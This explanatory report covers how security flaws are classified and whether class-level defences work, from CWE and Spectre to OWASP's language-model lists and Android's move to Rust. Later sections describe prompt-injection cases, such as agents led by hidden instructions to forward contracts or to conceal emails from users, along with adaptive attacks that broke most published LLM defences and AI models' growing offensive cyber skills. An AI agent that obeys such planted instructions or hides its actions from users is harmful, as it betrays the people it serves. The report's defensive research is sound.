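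The total may be rising slowly partly because each entry takes a long time to write. MITRE thanks 26 people for their work on a single Version 5.0 entry, which covers hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit. A catalogue produced this way would grow slowly even if new kinds of flaw were appearing quickly.

### Spectre and prompt injection

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a kind of flaw in the processors of most computers. A processor often has to wait for a value from memory. To save time, it predicts what the program will do next and runs those instructions early, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results.

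Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a 16-item array before reading it. After several valid requests, an attacker asks for position 5,000, where the program keeps a secret. While the processor waits for the array's length to load, it predicts that the check will succeed. It reads the secret value, say 83, and uses it to fetch item 83 from another table. When the check fails, the processor discards this work, but item 83 remains in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker then times how long each item in the table takes to load and learns the secret from the fastest, item 83.

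The program in this example has the bounds check that Java adds to every array access, and the check works correctly. A program can therefore still have this leak even if its language prevents reads past the end of an array. Intel had sold processors with speculative execution since 1995, so the underlying condition had existed for about 23 years when researchers named the flaw. The flaw received its own entry, CWE-1420, only in 2024, when CWE 4.14 added four entries on the internal design of processors.

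An older category could have covered Spectre's result. The phrase "Exposure of Sensitive Information", which begins the title of CWE-1420, was already a familiar heading, and cryptographers had known since the 1990s that the time a computation takes can reveal a secret. But programmers could not have learned what to change from either idea. A programmer looking for a missing bounds check would have found that the code already had one.

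Prompt injection got its name much sooner after the conditions for it arose. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020, which let them easily put strangers' text into a large language model's prompt, and Simon Willison named the problem in September 2022. CWE 4.15 included it as an example under command injection in July 2024, and CWE 4.16 gave it its own entry four months later.

Classifying prompt injection as command injection was reasonable, but it implied that prompt injection could be fixed in a similar way. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language models, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, something developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

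Whether these two classes were new therefore depends on whether a defender needs a class to provide a label or a repair. Existing labels already covered both classes, but existing repairs did not, and defenders had lacked a repair for Spectre for 23 years before they knew they needed one.

### What the AI schemes sort

People who classify AI failures have not agreed on what to classify. The broadest scheme is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository combined 74 earlier frameworks and that most of the 1,725 risks in them fitted into 24 subdomains. NIST classifies attacks on machine learning, Microsoft classifies the ways AI agents fail, and OWASP keeps separate lists for language models and for agents. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) starts from reported incidents, as Christey's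 PLOVER did.

| Scheme | What it sorts | How its makers built it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks of every kind, from weapons to unemployment | They merged 74 frameworks |
| NIST (2025 edition) | Attacks, by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | They reviewed published research |
| Microsoft (2025) | Failures of agents, with or without an attacker | They used red-team exercises and interviews |
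| OWASP, language models (2026) | Security risks of a model used as a component | They combined a vote with incident data |
| OWASP, agents (December 2025) | Security risks of a model that acts through tools | They relied on experts' judgement |
| CORTEX (2025) | Technical faults and the harms that follow | They grouped over 1,200 incidents |

The people who make a taxonomy largely choose how many classes it has, so the number doesn't show how many kinds of AI failure exist. CORTEX has seven domains, 29 groups and more than 120 detailed types, while OWASP always chooses ten.

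The classes also overlap, partly because a single scheme may mix causes with effects. In the MIT repository, "competitive dynamics" is a cause, "false information" is something a system produces, and "inequality and unemployment" is a harm. If a company rushes out a model to beat a rival and the model gives false medical advice, the failure could fall under either of the first two. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The repository places each risk in the most relevant class, but the classes are not presented as mutually exclusive.

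A scheme can avoid this confusion by labelling each incident's cause and harm separately. Krawczyk and colleagues describe two sets of labels in the AI Incident Database that do this. One, called GMF, records what a system was for, which technology it used and why it failed, and lets labellers state how confident they are. The other records who was harmed and in which sector. If a face recognition system contributes to a wrongful arrest, an analyst could record the arrest as the harm and insufficient training data as a possible cause. Few contributors fill in either set, though, so the database can't yet show which causes lead to which harms.

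OWASP's two lists overlap for a different reason. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the language-model list covers a model used as part of an application, and the agent list applies instead when the model can use tools, keep memories between sessions and set off further events. A shop's chatbot would move from the first list to the second when its developer lets it issue refunds, even if the model stays the same.

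New kinds of harm can also fall outside an existing scale. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate all 24 of the repository's risks, one of which is harm to AI systems. None of the scale's ten areas of harm included an AI system as a possible victim. The researchers told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement about the risk.

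### Ten places on OWASP's list

OWASP's list of risks for language models has had three editions. Cyber Compliance Watch gives the ten risks in the first edition, and SC Media gives those in the August 2026 edition. Six appear in both under much the same names: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, poisoning and output handling. "Denial of service" has become "unbounded consumption", which also covers some theft of models, and "overreliance" is closely related to the later edition's "misinformation". Insecure plugins no longer have their own entry. The two new entries are the exposure of hidden instructions and weaknesses in the indexes that a system uses to look up documents.

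The list has stayed fairly stable for a technology that has changed so much, but it has only ten places, so new problems have to replace old ones or fit inside them. In 2026 the prompt injection category expanded to include instructions hidden in images and audio. Poisoning now covers attacks that corrupt a model during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, and output handling now includes text that sends control codes to a programmer's terminal.

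Widening a class to include a new failure is reasonable if the old repair still works. A program that makes a model's output safe for a web page can do the same for a terminal, so the control codes belong with the older cases. Hidden audio instructions are harder to place because a filter that reads text will miss them. But an agent that cannot send email can't be made to send it by either text or audio instructions. The wider class is therefore much more useful to a developer who limits permissions than to one who relies on filters.

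### The missing prompt injections

The 2026 edition is also the first to compare expert opinion with a count of incidents. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to Wilson, automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the practitioners' vote had a 75% weight in the final ranking and the incident data 25%.

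The vote and the count ranked two risks, prompt injection and misinformation, very differently. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but the count alone would have left it out of the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the count. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

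OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the low count is poor evidence for it. OWASP treats the low count as compatible with ranking prompt injection first, even though a high count would have been a reason for the same ranking. To test the explanation, a researcher could count blocked attempts, or compare companies that spend heavily on blocking attacks with similar companies that don't. If OWASP is right, the companies that spend less should suffer many more successful attacks.

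The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's view that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if most of the protection comes from the software around the model, such as limits on what an agent can send.

Labelling may explain more of the gap. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how OWASP arranges its ten risks in three rings. Prompt injection is an entry point, excessive agency helps an attack spread, and sensitive information disclosure is a final impact. Suppose an assistant forwards a contract because of an instruction in a stranger's email. All three risks are present, so an analyst who may choose only one label has no obvious choice. If analysts file 100 such incidents under disclosure, the count for prompt injection will be zero, even though it was part of every one.

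Another OWASP report makes this more likely. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises the report's review of agent incidents, most of which involve prompt injection. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten risks on its agent list. The review and the count cover different incidents, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the contrast makes most sense if many incidents caused by prompt injection are labelled as something else.

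The choice of databases could produce the same pattern. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products rather than successful attacks, and databases of AI harm over-represent failures that reach the news. This would lower the count for prompt injection and raise it for misinformation even if both happened equally often.

Practitioners may also overrate a famous attack. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what people worry about, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Attackers often have easier routes. In March 2026 someone planted a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, and people downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in three hours.

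Each of these explanations calls for a different response, but the ranking can't show which is right. If the defences are working, companies should keep paying for them. If the labels are wrong, the database needs correcting, and if practitioners are mistaken, some of the money should go elsewhere. OWASP openly describes the list as a product of consensus, and it gives the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data can't overturn the list. But because the ranking averages worry and recorded harm, it doesn't estimate either one.

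### Testing whether a class is stable

A stable set of classes should also fit later incidents, and there is some evidence that existing classes do this for AI. All the actions that Guru and colleagues recorded from banned accounts fitted ATT&CK, and Claw Times reports that OWASP mapped each of eight major incidents from early 2026 to both of its existing lists. However, OWASP chose the incidents, wrote the lists and did the mapping, so this wasn't an independent test. Muhammad and colleagues can't test their classes on their 1,200 incidents, because they built the classes from them.

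The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in the wild, postmark-mcp, went through fifteen harmless versions before its author added a line of code that stole data. The technology was new, but authors who gain users' trust and then abuse it through an update are an old problem in software supply chains. Checking each update before installing it would help with both MCP servers and other software.

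A fairer test would be to freeze a list of classes, wait a year, and ask outsiders to sort the new incidents, with "none of these" as an option. Even then, the incidents could all fit because the classes are vague, as they would if the only class were "the system did something harmful".

Different people should also put the same incident in the same class. A simple percentage can be misleading here. Suppose two analysts each sort 100 incidents into "misinformation" and "other", and each puts 80 under misinformation. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of incidents. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

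κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the analysts agree on 70 incidents, kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06, which is barely better than chance.

Neither OWASP's count nor the survey by Saeri and colleagues measures this kind of agreement. Automated classifiers can be consistent and still wrong, since they may repeat the same mistake. The survey asked experts how severe each risk was, not which class an incident belonged to, and it let them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have imagined different chains of events for the same risk. Software security gives some reason for caution, since the detection products that Virkud and colleagues compared seldom agreed on labels. CWE 4.12 added notes to every entry on how to use it as a label, which suggests that analysts did not always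 agree.

Finally, a developer should be able to work out from a class what to fix. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce a 2025 report from AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, about a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model gave biased results for the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]", depending on the country. AVID's labels for the problem are bias, group fairness and the deployment stage. These describe it well enough, but they wouldn't lead a developer to the cause, which may lie in the training data, long before deployment.

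OWASP's misinformation class, like "denial of service", names a result instead of a cause. An answer can be false because the model invented a fact, the question was ambiguous or the data was biased, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Excessive agency works better as a class. OWASP traces it to unnecessary functions, permissions or autonomy, and a developer can list and remove each of these. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own faults. He adds that an agent's behaviour is never quite the same twice, so nobody can approve it in advance. That is a good argument against trying to classify everything an agent might do, but a weaker one against a class defined by permissions, which a developer can check before the agent acts.

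## Has working by class reduced harm?

A stable set of classes is useful only if preventing a class leads to fewer successful attacks. Most of the available evidence is indirect, because it consists of counts of flaws instead of attacks. The best of it comes from Android, where Google began moving new development to memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust around 2019.

### Memory errors in Android

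Memory errors, which memory-safe languages largely rule out, made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 (Google, 2024), 36% in 2022 (Google, 2022) and 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024). Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

| Year | Memory errors | Share of Android's vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | About 70 |
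| 2022 | 85 | 36% | About 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | About 115 |
| 2025 | – | Under 20% | – |

The last column assumes that each year's count and share describe the same set of flaws. The number of memory errors fell overall but rose slightly in 2023, while their share kept falling.

Google did not rewrite Android's old code, and most of the code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Its explanation is that most flaws are in new code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in older code, so the total falls once programmers stop adding new ones. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the share that remains after *t* years is:

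e^(−t/λ)

Flaws in Android last about 2.5 years on average. After five years, e^(−2), or about 14%, of them remain, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. Lifetimes from a study of open-source software give a smaller factor of 3.4.

Suppose a program contains 1,000 memory errors and its programmers add 400 a year. If each error lasts an average of 2.5 years before someone fixes it, about 400 are also fixed each year, and the total stays at 1,000. If the programmers then write all new code in Rust and add no more memory errors, about 135 will remain after five years, even if nobody rewrites the old code.

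This calculation relies on the lifetimes of flaws that have been found, and old code may contain many others. Jay Gazlay, who oversees vulnerability management at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said in October 2026 that AI tools were finding "a tremendous number of vulnerabilities" in software that nobody had formally verified (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). If much of that software is old, ageing code may be less safe than Google's curve suggests.

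Google also tested its existing code more heavily and hardened Android's memory management during these years. It argues that these measures can't explain the whole fall, because other projects with the same tools saw no major shift in their mix of flaws. It doesn't name those projects, and it accepts that a correlation with language choice doesn't prove causation.

A comparison of languages within Android is more convincing. Vander Stoep counts one memory error in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. About 4% of the Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in `unsafe` blocks, which would contain about 200 memory errors if they were as error-prone as C. The comparison favors Rust somewhat because researchers have had less time to find flaws in newer code, but that is unlikely to explain a several-thousand-fold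 difference.

The one Rust error was a buffer overflow in a component called CrabbyAVIF, and Google caught it before release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Android's default memory allocator, which put inaccessible areas around the relevant block of memory so that an overflow into them would crash the program. This exploit mitigation protected against an error that removal by construction had not prevented.

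### What the Android figures leave out

Vulnerabilities other than memory errors roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, which explains part of the fall in memory errors' share. Google reported about 20 vulnerabilities a month in total throughout that period. Researchers may have turned to other kinds of flaw as memory errors became scarcer, or Android's growth may have produced more of them. The total later fell to a projected 150 or so for all of 2024.

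Memory errors were also the most dangerous kind. In 2022 they made up 36% of the vulnerabilities but 86% of those with the highest severity rating and 89% of those that an attacker could exploit remotely. Over the previous few years, they were 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. A flaw that lets an app bypass one permission usually exposes only specific data, whereas a memory error may give an attacker everything the program can reach. The smaller share of memory errors therefore probably made Android users safer, even though the total number of vulnerabilities stayed level.

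That remains an inference, because Google does not report how many Android flaws attackers exploited each year or how many people they harmed. The figures also leave out the code that phone makers add to the Android platform. According to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA added an out-of-bounds write in Samsung's mobile devices to KEV, its list of exploited flaws, in November 2025.

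Google says the change of programming language extends an approach that had already had "remarkable success" in eliminating other classes of vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting. The approach builds a safety rule into the language or the interface, as Trusted Types does for web pages. But Google gives no counts of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities before and after it adopted safe interfaces, so this claim is much weaker evidence than the Android data.

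### Unforgivable vulnerabilities

The record of the wider industry is much worse. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection came first and second in MITRE's 2025 Top 25, which ranks weaknesses by how common and severe they are. Joe Jarzombek pointed out, in an email responding to CISA's announcement of the list in December 2025, that five of the 25 had also been on the first list in 2009. He asked at what point releasing software with these weaknesses becomes negligence.

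MITRE had raised a similar question two years before that first list. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, set out five criteria for a flaw that should never appear in software whose developers had considered security:

- Many developers, including well-known vendors, have made the same mistake before.
- Books and articles explain the problem.
- The flaw is obvious to anyone who thinks about possible attacks.
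- The simplest form of the attack works.
- A tester could find the flaw within five minutes.

An unforgivable vulnerability has both the precedents and the published advice, and meets at least two of the other three criteria. A login form that allows SQL injection when someone types an apostrophe into the username field would qualify. A flaw that an attacker can reach only by a complicated route around otherwise solid protection is more forgivable. The judgement also changes over time. Few people knew about format string flaws in 2001, but they were well known by 2007.

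Christey listed 13 candidate vulnerability classes. CISA later found most of them, in some form, in the 2023 edition of MITRE's list, although developers had known for years how to prevent most of these classes at scale.

CISA returned to the subject in August 2026, in its Vulnerability Review for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that three of the ten most common weakness types would have counted as unforgivable by the 2007 standard. This stretches the standard, since Christey's criteria apply to individual flaws, and a SQL injection flaw could take a tester anywhere from five minutes to a month to find.

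The review also finds that 41.5% of the entries in KEV map to "stubborn" weaknesses, types that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. Attackers still benefit from long-known types of mistakes. However, the definition selects weaknesses that are common every year, so it is unsurprising that they account for many exploited flaws. A single percentage also can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. CISA would need to apply the same definition and labels to earlier years to find out.

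Such figures depend heavily on how flaws are labelled. In a security vendor's post, *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security*, Gale (2026) says the review ranks "improper input validation" as the most frequent weakness in KEV. Jarzombek's figures, from MITRE's analysis of a single year, include only two exploited flaws under that label. The two sources cover different periods, but they may also label flaws differently, because an analyst can describe many injection flaws as a failure to validate input.

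### What attackers use

The weaknesses researchers report most often differ from those attackers exploit most often. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) compares the two groups using 182 exploited vulnerabilities. The counts of exploited flaws below come from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) and from Jarzombek.

| Weakness | Rank in the Top 25 | Rank among exploited flaws | Exploited flaws |
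|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Outside the top ten | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | Outside the top ten | 0 |
| Use of freed memory | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 4 | 11 |

MITRE suggests that researchers may report some weaknesses often because scanning tools find them easily, whereas attackers may prefer flaws that let them run their own code. It also warns that defenders may miss some kinds of attack. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker tricks a logged-in user into sending a valid request, which may look normal to the people defending the website. The zero for this weakness in the table therefore doesn't prove that nobody exploited it.

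On this evidence, a company that eliminated cross-site scripting would remove many reported flaws but only a few of the known exploited ones. Three of the top ten exploited weaknesses are memory errors, so Google's choice to focus on that class looks sensible.

KEV has limits as a measure of harm too. It grew by 187 entries in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek (2026), but 94 of the 2025 additions were flaws that had been public since 2024 or earlier. Gale notes that another tracker, VulnCheck, found evidence of exploitation for 884 vulnerabilities in 2025, so KEV misses many exploited flaws. KEV also counts each flaw once, whether it affected one victim or thousands of organisations, as in the SQL injection campaign against a single file transfer application.

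Financial losses would be a better measure. gHale (2026), in *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities*, cites Cyentia Institute estimates that a ransomware incident costs an organisation $3.7 million on average and that an organisation has a 10% chance of an attack each year. Together they imply an expected loss of about $370,000 a year. But these figures don't break down the losses by weakness, so they can't show how much eliminating any one class would save.

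### Rare on websites, common in the records

The UK's NCSC has remarked that SQL injection is now rare in websites, yet it ranks second in the Top 25. Both can be true, because the number of vulnerabilities can rise while the share of sites that have them falls. Suppose 10% of a million websites were once vulnerable to SQL injection, and 1% of 20 million are now. The rate would have fallen by 90%, but the number of vulnerable sites would have doubled from 100,000 to 200,000.

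The Top 25 counts CVE records, not websites. A flaw in a website that a shop wrote for itself gets no record, while a flaw in an add-on for building websites gets one record whether ten shops use it or 50,000 do. To check the NCSC's remark, a researcher would have to test a random sample of websites every year by the same method.

The number of records also depends on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. It attributes much of the growth to research with AI tools. MITRE's 2025 ranking drew on 39,080 records from one year. A rise of that size could hide a fall in how often programmers make a given mistake.

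### A failed method or a neglected one

According to SC Media's *CISA urges software vendors to adopt secure by design practices*, CISA blames the survival of old classes on software producers' organisational culture and development workflows, not on technical complexity. The KEV percentages fit that explanation, but they would look the same if the fixes were too difficult for ordinary developers to use. The NCSC examines this possibility by identifying 11 main mitigations for the weaknesses in the 2023 Top 25 and scoring how easy each one is to implement, taking account of costs and how widely people understand it.

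Flaws should keep appearing in code that uses the fix if the method fails, but should be concentrated in code without it if the problem is adoption. The Android comparison strongly supports the second explanation for memory errors. MITRE's label for SQL injection doesn't record whether the faulty query used parameters, but an analyst could check this in a sample of new records. The design of parameterised queries suggests that most of the faulty queries would not have used them. The exceptions would show what the fix doesn't cover, such as table names.

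Christey's 2007 paper helps explain how individual products can improve while the industry's list barely changes. He drew on more than 25,000 vulnerabilities and saw products pass through seven rough phases, from obvious flaws in basic features to rare ones that only experts can find. In the middle phases, developers often fix one input and leave similar ones exposed. They typically eliminate the common types only after a systematic review of the code. Leading web servers had reached the last two phases by 2007, while many internet telephone products were still in the first two. If new products keep starting in the first phase, old classes will stay near the top of the list even though older products have largely eliminated them.

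The evidence therefore suggests that poor adoption is the main explanation, but this only partly defends the method, because a fix that most vendors ignore does little for their customers. Google could change the language of new Android code because it controls the platform, and the change may also have been easier than expected. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google reverses medium and large ones about a quarter as often. A small vendor without experienced Rust programmers may not benefit as much. Help Net Security points out that replacing large C and C++ programs can take years, although Google avoided most of that work by changing only new code. Help Net Security also notes that CISA's review doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges by vendors have achieved so little.

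AI agents will probably show the same divide. A company that runs one agent for all its customers can impose a limit on every copy at once, much as Google did with new Android code. People who assemble their own agents from MCP servers would each have to choose the safer design, like the thousands of developers who still build database queries by joining text.

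## Do class-level defences hold against an attacker who adapts?

A company that can add a defence to every copy of an agent gains little if attackers can design around it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs an attack to get past it. Many published defences for language models have been tested only against a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed, which is an easier test.

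Blocking known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will block others in the same class. Suppose a developer collects 100 known prompt injections and trains a filter until it blocks them all. The filter scores 100% whether it has learned what prompt injections have in common or only what those 100 have in common. *PIArena* (2026) compares defences across several benchmarks and finds that defences that work on one often fail on others.

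A fixed test also measures a defence's average failure rate, but an attacker may need only one success. If a filter misses 1% of possible wordings, an attacker who tries 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some situations are probably much harder to attack than others. But a buyer who saw only the 4.7% would badly underestimate how often a patient attacker succeeds.

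### Twelve defences, tested again

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had claimed attack success rates near zero (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). The researchers followed each defence's original tests, added some others, and chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

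| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt, such as repeating the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for each |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate model that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
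| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | 100% for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

The success rate of fixed attacks had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a subset of the scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

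Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, not how many resources it would take. They allowed plenty of computing power and let the automated attacker see the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not have. The attack success rates therefore don't predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed, and the researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also warn against comparing the rates of different defences, because the tests differed.

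Other researchers have found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. The adaptive rate is far below 90%, but the fixed tests still understated the success rate by about half.

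All 12 defences in the 2025 study depend on a model responding correctly to text that the attacker wrote. None of them uses ordinary software to limit an agent's actions, as CaMeL does, so the study is not evidence against that approach.

### A public contest and a stronger attacker

Another public contest tested 13 models as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, a contestant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in its reply to the user. In one scenario, the goal was to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

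The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model was vulnerable. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, though many may have been reusing the same ideas. They had an advantage over most real attackers because they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

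Newer models resist these attacks better. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But this is another fixed test, so it doesn't show how well the models would resist an attacker who adapts.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a new adaptive attacker, a group of AI agents that could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. They gave it harmless goals unrelated to the user's request, such as getting an agent that was booking a tutor to record someone's blood pressure. To pass this test, a model has to ignore instructions from the wrong source, because recognising dangerous actions isn't enough.

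Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, still resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after all 320. None of the other six still resisted in more than 10 scenarios after 320 attempts. Google had turned off the defences it normally runs outside its models, so these figures measure the models alone.

The result also depended on the attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 76% of scenarios when an older Gemini model ran the attack, but in only 34% when Argon ran it. An unchanged defence can therefore become less effective when attackers get a better model.

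### Rules that the attacker cannot talk round

A few researchers have tested defences that run in ordinary code outside the model. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and let an adaptive attacker make ten attempts per round to extract them. Five defences that relied on a model failed between rounds 39 and 277. The first to fail combined a list of suspicious patterns with a model that screened the input. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, half of them against the filter combined with the other defences.

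This zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared word for word in the reply, which is exactly what the filter blocks. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the reply would have passed the filter and the researchers would have recorded no leak. The filter is also a denylist, though it checks outputs instead of inputs. MITRE's advice to leave secrets out of the instructions is safer.

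Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, tested a more general defence called Progent. Before an agent uses a tool, Progent checks the tool's name and inputs against a set of rules. On AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Progent relies on a model only to write and update the rules. An attack designed to target this step succeeded 2.6% of the time.

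The low rate is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one handwritten attack. The researchers note that disguising the attack to get past Progent may have made it less persuasive to the agent, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Under attack, the agent also completed fewer tasks with Progent (27%) than without it (45%).

Software history gives a better reason to expect such rules to hold. Parameterised queries and Java's bounds checks have withstood adaptive attackers because no input can change the rules they enforce. Attackers keep finding inputs that get past filters for dangerous characters. The 12 defences for language models resemble those filters, since each tries to recognise or resist hostile text.

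Enforcing a rule outside the attacked component does not stop an attacker who can cause the same harm without breaking the rule. Attackers did this when they reused existing code to get around non-executable memory. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks that use only permitted actions, and name these as the next thing to study.

### When AI systems search for flaws

AI systems can also do much of the work of attacking ordinary software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it.

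In April 2026 tests described in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. In results published in May, a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model) completed it in 6 of 10. AISI also reports that this checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10.

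Ten attempts per version are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions were equally capable, a difference at least as large as that between 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The result on the second range makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

A small increase in the success rate at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30% chance of completing the range would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance would require about 98.4%. Defenders who rely on an intruder eventually making a mistake could therefore lose much of their protection after a modest improvement in the model.

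The ranges differ from the networks of well-defended companies. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* summarises the April tests as showing that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

### Defences that rely on effort

Some exploit mitigations protect users mainly by making attacks expensive. Suppose getting past a phone's defences costs $1 million in skilled work, and the vendor blocks the exploit after its first use. Attackers would then target only victims worth more than $1 million to them. If AI reduces the cost to $50,000, many more people become worth attacking, even though the phone's defences haven't changed.

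Anthropic's researchers were most concerned about this kind of work when they tested Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. In Calif's work on Apple's memory protections, for example, the team had a working exploit within a week of finding the flaws with the model's help. But Calif's staff are experts, and nobody has published how long they would have taken without the model.

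AI weakens some mitigations more than others. A randomised address is as hard to guess as before, because skill doesn't help anyone predict a random number. But capable models make it easier to find a flaw that reveals the address.

Restricting one model would give defenders only limited relief, because more than one company has a model with similar cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics dispute Anthropic's claims because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, which is a fair objection to calling Mythos Preview unique.

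### Clearing flaws out of old code

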